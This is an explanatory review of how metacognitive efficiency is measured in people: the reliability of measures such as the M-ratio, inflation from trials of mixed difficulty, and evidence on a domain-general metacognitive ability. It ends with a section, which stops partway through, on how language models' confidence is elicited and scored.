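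Meta-noise changed by −0.29 and meta-uncertainty by 0.06. Rahnev apparently scored both so that higher means better, since he reports that all 17 scores fell when he damaged the ratings. Both parameters describe a loss, so higher values would ordinarily mean worse monitoring. Difficulty seems to have almost no effect on meta-uncertainty, but Rahnev acknowledges that this may partly reflect the measure's imprecision. Random scatter enlarges the standard deviation in the denominator of Cohen's d, which makes the effect look smaller.

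Guggenmos tested whether people with a higher d′ have a lower M-ratio, using data from 1,757 people in the Confidence Database with at least 400 trials each. Overestimating d′ automatically lowers the M-ratio (meta-d′/d′), so he computed d′ from half of each person's trials and the efficiency measures from the other half. The M-ratio fell as d′ rose, with a slope of −0.08, compared with −0.17 for the difference meta-d′ − d′. The slope disappeared when he used the logarithm of the M-ratio, although a weak negative correlation remained when he pooled everyone across studies. Individual estimates from Fleming's hierarchical model had the steepest slope of the ratio measures, at −0.19.

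This comparison is between people, so skill and self-monitoring might really be related. Rahnev's comparison avoids that problem because the same people did the easy and hard trials. Still, in both analyses the M-ratio tends to be slightly too low when performance is good. An effect of 0.18 would usually go unnoticed in a laboratory study of 30 people. An online study comparing two conditions in 240 people would have about an 80% chance of detecting it, and researchers could mistake it for a difference in self-monitoring.

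### Bias in the ratings and in the answers

People differ in how readily they give high confidence ratings. To imitate this difference without changing anyone's insight, Rahnev shortened each rating scale by one level in two ways. On a four-point scale, merging the bottom two levels turns ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 1, 1, 2 and 3. Merging the top two turns them into 1, 2, 3 and 3, which gives a higher average confidence from the same ratings.

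The M-ratio was higher in the second version (Cohen's d = 0.27). This agrees with Shekhar and Rahnev's finding that the M-ratio falls when the cut-off for high confidence becomes stricter, since merging the bottom levels leaves only the stricter cut-offs. The two results are not fully independent, because their striped-patch data are among the three datasets used here. The uncorrected measures depended more on confidence bias. Phi rose by 0.81 and AUROC2 by 0.51, while gamma fell by 0.61. AUROC2 was affected because a three-level scale gives only two points on its curve.

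The ratio version of gamma hardly changed, with an effect of 0.001, and the ratio version of AUROC2 changed by only 0.09. Meta-uncertainty rose by 0.27, like the M-ratio, and meta-noise fell by 0.21. Because the M-ratio and meta-noise moved in opposite directions, if one group of patients is more confident than another and scores higher on both measures, the difference in confidence is unlikely to explain both higher scores.

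There is much less evidence on response bias, the tendency to prefer one of the two answers. It comes from ten people who judged the tilt of striped patches under seven combinations of rewards and odds. In some conditions, one answer earned four points when correct and the other two, while in others, one tilt appeared three times as often as the other. People changed their answer criterion a great deal, but none of the 17 measures changed significantly. With ten people, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about one standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The experiment could therefore easily have missed an effect as large as the M-ratio's dependence on confidence bias. It also used only two levels of confidence, and Rahnev calls the result preliminary.

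### Reliable within a day, unreliable across days

To study whether good self-monitors differ from poor ones in their brains or mental health, researchers need a measure that ranks people consistently. Rahnev tested this consistency in two ways. For split-half reliability, he computed each score separately from a person's odd- and even-numbered trials and correlated the two across people. For test–retest reliability, he compared scores from different days of the letter task using the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people.

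| Trials per score | Split-half, average of 17 measures | Split-half, d′ | Across days, M-ratio | Across days, confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

With 100 trials in each half, every measure had a split-half correlation above 0.83. Across days, none of the ratio, difference or model-based measures reached 0.5 even with 400 trials.

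Both results can be true because odd and even trials alternate, so the two halves share whatever is peculiar to that session, such as tiredness, mood, or a new habit of using the scale. Someone who rates carelessly on Tuesday gets a low score from both halves of Tuesday's trials, but Thursday's score may be quite different. If the average split-half figure also holds for the M-ratio, then with 400 trials about 42% of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people, 3% from chance differences between the two halves, and 55% from changes between sessions that affect both halves alike.

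Some of these changes probably happen within a day. Increasing the number of trials from 100 to 400 nearly doubles the M-ratio's agreement across days but hardly changes the split-half figures. People's ratings may drift over a session, and a longer stretch of trials would average over more of that drift.

The uncorrected measures were more consistent across days, but this may have little to do with self-monitoring, because measures that depend on d′ can be stable just because d′ is. The day-to-day reliability of d′ was 0.84 with 400 trials. Average confidence was also very stable, with a reliability above 0.86 for every number of trials. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* reports a similar intraclass correlation of 0.86 for average confidence in 120 people who played a 40-trial game 15 times over eight weeks. How confident people tend to be therefore seems to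 be stable over time, while their measured efficiency varies a good deal from day to day.

The estimates of day-to-day reliability for all 17 measures come from only one dataset. Half of its participants received feedback on every trial, so participants may have learned at different rates over the week. However, Rahnev cites a study of 25 people that found similarly low day-to-day reliability for the M-ratio.

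The split-half correlations also need some caution, because Guggenmos found much lower ones for the M-ratio across many experiments in the Confidence Database. They were at most 0.6 with fewer than 400 trials in each half, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and about 0.85 with 600 to 800. He calls this test–retest reliability, but both halves came from the same data, split by alternating trials. Rahnev attributes the lower correlations to many of those experiments mixing conditions and manipulations, whereas he analysed one condition at a time in a few large datasets.

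That may well account for much of the gap, but in Rahnev's own figures, reliability rises more than expected as trials are added. If chance errors are independent from trial to trial, the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts that doubling the number of trials from 50 to 100 should raise a reliability of 0.42 to about 0.60, but the average rose to 0.86. Extreme scores at 50 trials might explain part of the jump, but until someone explains it, 100 trials is an optimistic minimum for comparing people.

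The reliability of the M-ratio depends on accuracy as well as the number of trials. In Guggenmos's simulations with 400 to 600 trials, it was about 0.4 at 60% accuracy and about 0.8 at 80%. In real experiments, reliability averaged 0.83 when people gave their answer and confidence in a single response, and 0.51 when they gave their confidence afterwards. The two groups of experiments also differed in other ways, though, and the letter task in Rahnev's analysis had high split-half reliability even though it used separate responses.

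Low reliability makes real relationships hard to find. Suppose that metacognitive efficiency has a true correlation of 0.5 with the thickness of some brain region, and that a scanner measures the thickness perfectly. If efficiency were also measured perfectly, a study would need about 30 people for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. With the M-ratio's day-to-day reliability at 400 trials, the expected correlation drops to 0.32 and the study needs over 70 people. At 100 trials, the correlation drops to 0.24 and the study needs more than 130. Correlations between people's scores in different domains shrink even more, because both scores are unreliable.

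Comparing conditions within the same people is less demanding because it doesn't require a stable ranking of those people. But an experimenter who tests a drug on Monday and a placebo on Friday could mistake an ordinary change between days for an effect of the drug, unless the order varies between people and the study includes enough people.

### Why mixed difficulty inflates the scores

Experimenters often keep everyone at the same accuracy with a staircase, a procedure that makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after errors. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, illustrate the drawback with an extreme case. Half the trials show a pattern with no contrast, so people can only guess, and half show it at full contrast, so everyone answers correctly, which makes overall accuracy 75%. Even with poor metacognition,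 anyone can give low confidence to the invisible patterns and high confidence to the obvious ones.

Two-thirds of this person's correct answers then have high confidence, and none of the errors do, so AUROC2 is 0.83. An ideal observer could also be right 75% of the time on patterns of a single medium contrast. If this observer gives high confidence to two-thirds of correct answers, it also gives high confidence to 35% of errors, and AUROC2 is only 0.66. The first score is higher because the trials are easy to tell apart. Everyone would get that higher score, so the experiment would also hide real differences between people.

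Real staircases produce a milder version of this. Rahnev and Fleming reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people each judged contrast on 500 trials while a staircase held accuracy near 71%. They computed each score twice, once from all the trials and once from only the trials at the contrast that person saw most often, about 122 on average. Including every contrast raised the M-ratio by 0.18, a medium effect (Cohen's d = 0.59), and AUROC2 by 0.034. Performance did not differ significantly between the two sets of trials. The number of trials did not explain the result either, because random samples from all the contrasts, equal in size to the single-contrast set, gave a similar increase.

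A second mechanism probably contributes to the rise in the M-ratio. Mixing contrasts makes the evidence more variable, and this extra noise can raise the M-ratio if confidence has noise of its own. But this mechanism would lower AUROC2, phi and meta-d′, all of which rose, so Rahnev and Fleming do not consider it the main cause.

The inflation was larger for people whose staircase had varied more, and those people also tended to have lower M-ratios at the single contrast. This uneven inflation could distort comparisons between people, making poor self-monitors look closer to good ones than they are. The two correlations are not independent evidence, though, because both use the same noisy single-contrast score, and chance errors in that score could link them.

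Trials can also differ in difficulty when no staircase is used. Some photographs of faces are harder to recognise than others, people improve with practice, and their attention wanders. This variation may be one reason for the very high M-ratios in Fitousi's face-matching tests, in addition to the small number of trials.

Rahnev and Fleming recommend a single fixed level of difficulty or, if difficulty must vary, a separate score for each level. They also recommend plenty of practice beforehand and enough rest. If an experiment needs a staircase, small steps limit the inflation of scores, and researchers can include each person's contrast variability in the analysis. Including it corrects only part of the inflation, which is unlikely to increase linearly with the variability.

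### Choosing a design and a measure

Rahnev advises aiming for a d′ above 1, or about 69% correct in a two-choice task, because ratios become unstable at lower levels. Guggenmos prefers about 80% correct. Even among people with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, he found that 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. For studies with fewer than 600 trials per person, he suggests setting negative M-ratios to 0 and capping the rest at 1.6, so that a few extreme scores don't dominate the average.

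Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for comparing conditions and at least 400 for studying differences between people. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 for any study that uses the M-ratio. The stricter advice seems wiser for conclusions about individuals, because figures from 100 trials are so uncertain.

Rahnev found no measure that clearly outperformed the M-ratio. Meta-noise and the ratio versions of gamma and phi did about as well, and he keeps the M-ratio as the default largely because researchers already know it. He also recommends reporting more than one measure, ideally with opposite faults. For example, if patients perform worse than healthy people on a task, an uncorrected measure will underestimate their self-monitoring and a difference measure will overestimate it. If the patients score lower on both measures, their worse task performance does not explain the result.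 This check is especially useful when performance is near chance, where the ratios become unreliable.

The two model-based measures hardly correlated with each other across people, at 0.15, 0.03 and 0.06 in three experiments. Rahnev suggests that they may capture different aspects of metacognitive ability. But he analysed one level of difficulty at a time, where the underlying models make identical predictions if their criteria are free to move, so the two scores should rank people in nearly the same order. Estimation error or differences between the two fitting programs are at least as likely to explain the low correlations, so researchers can't assume that a disagreement between the two scores has a psychological cause.

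Rausch, in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, concludes that the field's reliance on the M-ratio (meta-d′/d′) is misplaced. He compared the truncated normal model behind the M-ratio with ten others in 13 experiments, and in every experiment at least one of the others fitted better. Rahnev found that the M-ratio depended only weakly on difficulty and confidence bias, which weakens Rausch's conclusion but doesn't contradict his finding about fit.

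Rahnev warns against automatically reading an M-ratio below 1 as a loss of signal between the decision and the confidence rating, or a ratio above 1 as a gain. Unstable confidence criteria can lower the ratio even if the rater has all the evidence used for the answer, and mixing easy and hard trials can raise it without any new evidence.

All six experiments tested perception, so the figures for memory, reasoning and general knowledge could differ. Every task had two choices, so the results don't show how the same person's scores would change with four options or an open question. Rahnev computed all the ratio and difference measures assuming that evidence for the two stimuli is equally variable.

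None of the 17 measures is an information measure such as meta-I or RMI. In *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, Knecht, Franz and Meyen announced in 2026 that they would run Rahnev's tests on such measures at the University of Tübingen, but they had apparently published no results by early December. Comparing easy and hard trials will be especially informative for RMI, which doubles for an ideal observer with normal noise when d′ rises from 1 to 2. If RMI rises as steeply in real data, researchers will need to match accuracy before using it to compare people, as they do with AUROC2.

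## Do people have one metacognitive ability across domains?

If people monitor all their thinking with one general ability, those who are good at noticing when they have misjudged a picture should also be good at noticing when they have misremembered a word. To test this, researchers give the same people several tasks, such as comparing pictures, recognising words and answering general knowledge questions, and ask for a confidence rating after every answer. They compute an efficiency score for each person in each task, usually the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′), and correlate the scores across people. A high correlation between two tasks means that people with better insight in one tend to have better insight in the other.

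Average scores can't show whether people have one metacognitive ability across domains. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 24 people averaged higher metacognitive efficiency for memory than for perception. It treats this, along with an index of how far apart each person's two scores were, as a sign of domain-specific limits. But everyone could score higher for memory by the same amount even if both scores depended on a single ability. The index is 0 only when a person's two scores are identical, so measurement error alone would keep its average above 0.

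The higher average for memory may come from the tasks themselves. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* found higher metacognitive efficiency for general knowledge than for perception. It suggests that a briefly shown picture fades before people rate their confidence, while their knowledge of a fact stays available. It also found significant correlations between the two tasks.

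### Correlations between perception, memory and knowledge

In a 2018 meta-analysis of 19 experiments, the average correlation in metacognitive ability was 0.55 between two perceptual tasks, but 0.09 (not significantly different from zero) between perception and memory tasks. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* argues that this does not prove the abilities are separate, because earlier studies had only 23 to 52 participants, used different measures, and often compared tasks with different formats.

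Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, examined how task format affects the association between metacognitive efficiency in vision and memory. Several earlier studies had paired a visual task in which people compared two stimuli with a memory task in which they saw one item and said whether it was old or new. Both tasks have two possible answers, but only the visual task shows both alternatives. Lee and colleagues ran three online experiments with 100 people each, using clusters of circles as stimuli in both the visual and memory tasks. Each person did 120 trials of each task, and a staircase procedure adjusted difficulty to keep accuracy near 75%.

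| Visual task | Memory task | Correlation between M-ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two clusters has larger circles? | Which of two patterns appeared before? | 0.31 |
| Which of two clusters has larger circles? | Did this pattern appear before? | 0.07 |
| Are these circles larger or smaller than medium? | Did this pattern appear before? | 0.09 |

Only the first correlation was significant. The third experiment used single stimuli in both tasks, so matching the formats was not enough to produce a significant correlation. Lee and colleagues suspect that "no" answers in the memory task are the reason, because it is hard to judge how sure to be that something is absent. In the second experiment, the average meta-d′ was 1.51 after "yes" answers and 0.99 after "no" answers.

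This gap may not reflect a difference in insight. If old patterns produce more variable evidence than new ones, the M-ratio in the yes-or-no memory task is distorted, which can create a gap by itself and would make a real correlation between the domains harder to see.

The evidence that format matters is weaker than it looks from the three correlations. The difference between the first two was significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.039), but would not have been in a two-tailed test. The difference between the first and third is not significant even in a one-tailed test of the same kind. The safest conclusion is that metacognitive ability in perception and memory can be modestly correlated when people compare two alternatives in both tasks.

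*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* followed this approach with four tasks and 181 young adults in Grenoble. Each task had 40 trials with two alternatives:

- **Word pairs:** after studying 40 pairs, people saw one word of a pair and chose its partner.
- **Knowledge:** people answered questions on topics such as art, sport and geography.
- **Dots:** people chose the circle that contained more dots.
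- **Letters and numbers:** people saw a sequence such as 7A5N2 for a second, added up the numbers, and chose the answer with the right total and letters (14AN).

People rated their confidence from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The experimenters calculated each correlation between M-ratios in two ways. The plain method estimates each person's M-ratio separately and then correlates the estimates. The hierarchical method, explained below, estimates the correlation and everyone's M-ratios at the same time.

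| Pair of tasks | Plain correlation | Hierarchical correlation | 95% interval for the hierarchical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and knowledge | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.94 |
| Dots and letters | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.89 |
| Word pairs and letters | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.24 to 0.63 |
| Word pairs and knowledge | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| Knowledge and letters | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.16 to 0.65 |
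| Word pairs and dots | 0.10 | 0.28 | −0.03 to 0.60 |

Five of the six hierarchical intervals exclude zero, but only the first two plain correlations were significant after correction for multiple tests. Skill at the tasks does not explain the strongest link, between the dots and knowledge tasks, because performance on those two tasks was uncorrelated. Each pair of tasks shares between about 8% and 48% of its variation, calculated by squaring the hierarchical correlation.

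These estimates depend on very little data per person. The average d′ of 2.58 in the letters task corresponds to about 90% correct, so a typical participant made four errors in 40 trials, and their M-ratio depended heavily on their confidence in those four answers. *Multidomain Metacognitive Task Assessment*, a pilot study that reanalysed the data before redesigning the tasks, found substantial ceiling effects and missing confidence ratings, and concludes that these problems weaken the case for a general factor. The original experimenters had also planned an analysis based on AUROC2, and adopted the hierarchical model only after collecting the data. They had a good reason, since AUROC2 rises when a task gets easier, but the result needed a test planned in advance.

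The common ability could be fairly narrow. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* suggests that it may be skill at judging how difficult a question is. In the dots task, the two circles differed by 1 to 25 dots, so people could see which trials were hard. In the knowledge task, people largely agree on which facts are obscure. The word-pair task gives fewer clues to difficulty, which might explain why it had the weakest correlation with the dots task. Mixing easy and hard trials also inflates M-ratios, and someone who judges difficulty well could benefit from this in several tasks. An experiment that held difficulty constant within each task would show how much of the correlation remains.

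Lund, Correa and colleagues (2025) tested this in a preregistered study, *Domain generality in metacognitive ability*. They compared visual perception, memory for recent events and two kinds of general knowledge, nutrition and global economics. They adapted the knowledge tasks to each person's performance. Efficiency again correlated across domains, even after they controlled for cognitive ability, with up to 15–20% of variation in common (correlations of up to about 0.39 to 0.45).

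The two knowledge tasks had the weakest link, although they looked alike and people performed equally well on both. If people had one self-monitoring ability for knowledge and another for vision, this pair should have had the strongest link. Lund and colleagues suggest that people may already hold different beliefs about how much they know in each subject. *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs*, a study of 330 people that also covered nutritional and socioeconomic facts, fits this suggestion because it found that people revise beliefs about their own ability separately for each domain.

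*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* (2026) examined many tasks together rather than in pairs. It used confirmatory factor analysis on ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 adults. In this method, researchers specify which underlying abilities might affect which tasks, then check how well each proposed model reproduces the observed correlations. If all the tasks drew on one metacognitive ability, a single factor would be enough to explain the correlations. If perceptual and thinking tasks drew on different metacognitive abilities, tasks of the same kind would correlate more strongly with each other than with tasks of the other kind.

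The analysis supported weak domain generality, with one module for perceptual tasks and another for cognitive tasks. *Towards a common conceptual space for metacognition in perception and memory* (Mazancieux, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) calls domain generality "weak" when domains have their own monitoring but share some processes in some circumstances, and "strong" when the same mechanism monitors every domain.

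Two modules summarize the ten tasks reasonably well, but they do not fit the earlier results neatly. In the Grenoble experiment, knowledge was more strongly linked to the dots task (0.69) than to word-pair memory (0.41), although knowledge and memory should belong to the same module. The intervals are wide enough for this difference to be chance. Lund and colleagues also found only a weak link between two knowledge tasks, which is unexpected if both belong to a cognitive module.

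Brain studies also count against the strong version. Mazancieux and colleagues describe patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex who had poor metacognitive efficiency in perception but not in memory, although they performed the tasks as well as the comparison groups. In healthy people, magnetic stimulation that disrupted the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, changed efficiency in memory but not in vision. Both results would be hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for all domains, but not with separate mechanisms that share some steps.

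### How unreliable scores hide a correlation

Unreliable scores shrink a correlation, and a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score A × reliability of score B)

As the previous section reported, the M-ratio's reliability across days was 0.42 with 400 trials. If the scores in two tasks both had this reliability, two perfectly correlated abilities would produce an observed correlation of only

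1 × √(0.42 × 0.42) = 0.42

A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.21. The largest earlier sample, 52 people, would give about a one-in-three chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would require about 175 people. With 100 trials per task and a reliability of 0.23, the same true correlation would appear as 0.12, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 600 people. The earlier failures to find a correlation between perception and memory are therefore weak evidence that none exists.

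Adding participants reduces the random scatter in a correlation, but only adding trials per person reduces this downward bias. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) make this point in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, about tasks that measure how well people suppress a distraction, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. A large study with few trials can therefore give a precise estimate that is too low.

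One could estimate the true correlation by reversing Spearman's formula and dividing the observed correlation by the reliability, but the estimate depends on which reliability one uses. For Lee and colleagues' correlation of 0.31, Rahnev's average split-half figure for 100 trials (0.86) gives 0.36. Guggenmos's lower split-half figure of 0.6 gives 0.52. The day-to-day figure of 0.23 gives 1.35, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

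The impossible value could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from about 0.11 to 0.48. But using day-to-day reliability is also a problem. Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, and Lee and colleagues' participants did both tasks in one session. Someone who was tired or careless that day might have rated their confidence badly in both, which can raise the correlation between tasks. When testing is spread over several days, such temporary states also lower the reliability of each task. Mazancieux and colleagues warn that attention, motivation and mood can create "spurious" domain generality, in which scores correlate without any shared metacognitive process. Testing the two tasks on different days would remove at least the temporary influences.

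Spearman's correction is also unstable when reliability is low. In a simulation by Rouder and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.80, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1.

### Does the hierarchical model find the true correlation?

*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* extends Fleming's hierarchical model for groups. The extended model treats each person's four log M-ratios as a single draw from a joint normal distribution, whose parameters include the correlations between tasks. The prior on each correlation is uniform from −1 to 1. Because the model accounts for the uncertainty in each person's scores, it can be used to estimate correlations in the differences between people that random error does not explain.

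In simulations from the same paper, the hierarchical estimates were closer to the true correlations than the plain ones with 40 trials per task. With 400 trials, this advantage disappeared. But the experimenters generated the data with parameters from their own fitted model, so the simulations show that the hierarchical method works if the model is correct, and they don't test whether the model describes people accurately.

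The size of the increase is also about what one would expect if the model were only undoing the effect of random error. If the hierarchical estimates were the true correlations, dividing the plain correlation by the hierarchical one would give the reliability of the plain scores. For five of the six pairs in the table above, the result is between 0.29 and 0.41, which is plausible for 40 trials, since Rahnev's split-half reliability was 0.42 with 50 trials. For word pairs and knowledge, it is only 0.12, but the plain correlation of 0.05 is itself very uncertain.

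Mazancieux and colleagues note, however, that hierarchical estimation can inflate correlations. In an example from Rouder and colleagues, the true correlation was 0.78. The correlation calculated without a hierarchical model was 0.33, and the correlation between the hierarchical model's estimates for individuals was 0.91. In Rouder and colleagues' wider simulations, hierarchical models corrected the downward bias, but the estimated correlations were still very imprecise. They concluded that the models are mainly useful for showing how uncertain the correlations are.

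The prior can bias estimated correlations upward or downward. *Estimating Correlations Across Tasks In Experimental Psychology* compared three common priors in simulations. All three recovered the true correlations when their settings matched the truth and there were few tasks. The inverse Wishart prior inflated the correlations when it assumed too little variation between people and deflated them when it assumed too much. The LKJ prior was largely unaffected by wrong settings. The Grenoble model used none of these three priors, so its bias, if any, is unknown.

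*Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* again found higher correlations with hierarchical estimation, which would be expected whether the model removes error or inflates the correlations. Lee and colleagues found a correlation by fitting each person separately, so finding some correlation doesn't depend on using a hierarchical model. But the method does affect the correlation's size, so a hierarchical figure such as 0.69 is better read as a range from moderate to very strong.

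### Shared habits of using the scale

With a more reliable score, people's rating habits could still make M-ratios correlate between tasks even if metacognitive ability did not. The M-ratio depends slightly on how readily people give high ratings, and people carry this habit from task to task. In the Grenoble experiment, average confidence correlated between tasks at 0.19 to 0.39.

The effect is probably small for average confidence alone. Suppose it correlates at 0.39 between two tasks, and at 0.3 with the M-ratio within each task. If nothing else connected the two M-ratios, they would correlate at

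0.3 × 0.39 × 0.3 = 0.04

Even if average confidence and the M-ratio had a correlation of 0.6 within each task, this would produce a correlation of only 0.14 between M-ratios on different tasks. Average confidence would have to be far more closely tied to the M-ratio, or far more similar across tasks, to account for the correlations of 0.3 and above.

Average confidence is not the only rating habit, though. Some people spread their ratings over the whole scale and others keep them close together. Hu, Yang and Luo (2022), in *Are the Contributions of Processing Experience and Prior Beliefs to Confidence Ratings*, studied a parameter that affects this spread. In their model, people combine two sources when they rate confidence: their experience on the current trial, such as how easily a word came to mind, and their prior belief about how good they are at the task. The weight on experience is

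P_exp = 1 / (1 + σ²)

where σ is large if the person regards experience as a poor guide. With a σ of 0.5, experience gets 80% of the weight and the ratings vary a lot from trial to trial. With a σ of 2, it gets 20%, and the ratings stay close to the person's general opinion of their ability.

In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, 68 people each did 200 trials of a colour task and 200 of a word-recognition task. Across three experiments and a set of meta-analyses, P_exp correlated significantly between perception and memory, while the M-ratio correlated relatively weakly. Hu and colleagues conclude that the process behind confidence ratings may be more general than M-ratios suggest. They argue that the available clues can predict accuracy better in one task than in another, so a person who uses clues the same way in both can still have quite different M-ratios.

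Alternatively, P_exp may partly reflect how a person habitually uses the rating scale. Someone who tends to use both ends would have a high P_exp in every task, regardless of their insight. P_exp does not measure whether ratings are higher for correct answers, so a correlation in P_exp across tasks shows a common style or process of rating but not a common ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

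Hu and colleagues also point out that M-ratios can fail to correlate within a single domain. They cite an experiment by Samaha and Postle in which M-ratios for judging a stimulus's orientation were uncorrelated with those for judging its contrast, although both tasks are visual. This result and the weak link between nutrition and economics make a low correlation between two domains hard to interpret. Researchers need at least two tasks within each domain to know whether the subject matter lowered the correlation or any change of task would have.

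### Choosing between two decisions

In the confidence forced choice, a person makes two decisions in a row and then says which one they trust more, instead of rating their confidence on a scale. Someone who is confident about everything still has to pick one, so a general tendency towards high or low confidence cancels out. If people can tell which decision is more likely to be right, the decisions they pick should be correct more often than the ones they pass over.

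de Gardelle, Le Corre and Mamassian (2016), in *Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition*, used this method to find out whether people can compare confidence between senses. In the visual task, participants saw two striped patches in succession and judged whether the second was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from the first. In the auditory task, they heard two tones and judged whether the pitch went up or down. Staircases kept accuracy at about 80% in both. Each participant did four blocks of 100 pairs of decisions: two visual, two auditory, visual then auditory, and auditory then visual.

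If the brain recorded confidence in separate formats for vision and hearing, people would have to convert one into the other to compare them, and comparisons between the senses should be less precise than comparisons within one sense. De Gardelle and colleagues measured precision by how much better people discriminated the stimuli on the trials they chose as more trustworthy than on the trials they rejected. They divided the difference in sensitivity by the average of the two sensitivities. For example, if sensitivity was 1.31 on chosen trials and 0.69 on rejected ones, the index would be 0.62/1.00, or 62%.

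| | Compared with a decision in the same sense | Compared with a decision in the other sense |
|---|---|---|
| Visual decisions | 62% | 71% |
| Auditory decisions | 39% | 30% |

The average is 50.5% in both columns, so changing senses did not lower performance overall. In a Bayesian comparison, the results were 4.3 times as likely if there was no difference as if comparisons within one sense were better. This is moderate evidence from 20 people, and the study could have missed a small drop. People took slightly longer to compare decisions between senses (650 milliseconds against 585), but the difference was not quite significant. De Gardelle and colleagues suspect fatigue from switching tasks, because the people who slowed down most when choosing between decisions also slowed down most in the tasks.

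The forced choice removes a general confidence bias but not a preference for one task. De Gardelle and colleagues excluded a participant who trusted the auditory decision in 86% of comparisons with a visual one. Such a preference can hide good insight, because the person will choose the auditory decision even when they could tell that the visual one was more likely to be right.

De Gardelle and colleagues conclude that confidence works as a "common currency" for vision and hearing. This is a claim about a common scale within each person, which is different from a common ability across people. Someone whose confidence is precise for pictures but very noisy for sounds could still express both as a chance of being right, and so compare them without further loss. Someone else might monitor both senses equally well but lack a common scale, and so not know whether feeling "fairly sure" about a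 tone means the same as feeling "fairly sure" about a picture.

In the experiment, the index was much higher for visual than for auditory decisions, yet people could compare their confidence across the two. To find out whether the people who judged their visual decisions best also judged their auditory decisions best, researchers would have to correlate the indices across people, which needs far more than 20 participants. Mazancieux and colleagues found in their 2023 review that research on the common currency had only compared one sense with another. There was still no evidence that people can compare confidence in a memory with confidence in something they see without losing precision.

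## What do two-choice experiments on language models show?

A language model can take the same kind of test as a person, choosing between two answers and then rating its confidence in each choice. Experimenters can also run tens of thousands of trials cheaply, which removes much of the random error that makes human M-ratios (meta-d′ divided by d′) uncertain. But they can obtain a model's confidence in several ways, and the score depends on which one they choose.

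### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number or a phrase such as "fairly certain". This works with any model, even one that does not expose its internal probabilities, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out that most deployed models do not expose them.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When these probabilities are available, an experimenter can use them as a measure of confidence, called token-probability confidence. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.8 and "right" 0.2, its token-probability confidence in "left" is 80%.

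The third way is to ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and count how often the answers agree. If 17 of 20 answers are "left", the confidence in "left" is 85%.

Stated confidence and token probabilities can give different results for the same answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two in four models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. AUROC2 ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities but only from 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Each model later received its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". In most cases, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

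Token probabilities have their own problem, because they depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept the answers, the stated confidence and the grading fixed, and changed only the prompt in which they read the token probabilities. The average AUROC2 for token probabilities was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. Changing the prompt clearly reversed which method did better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. This may help explain why the earlier comparisons Kim and Kang cite disagree about which method is best.

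In a two-choice task, a model that gives the more probable answer bases both its answer and its token-probability confidence on the same quantity. An ideal observer in signal detection theory does the same, so the model's M-ratio should be near 1 if the theory's assumptions about noise hold. Figures in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), fit this expectation. One study converted multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones, used token probabilities, and found ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05. Another used stated confidence and found ratios of 0.62 to 0.92. The studies also differed in their models, questions and score calculations, so the method of obtaining confidence may not explain the gap.

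### Favourite numbers on the confidence scale

The lower ratios come from *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which examined how models use a confidence scale. Dai and Wang asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions, and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

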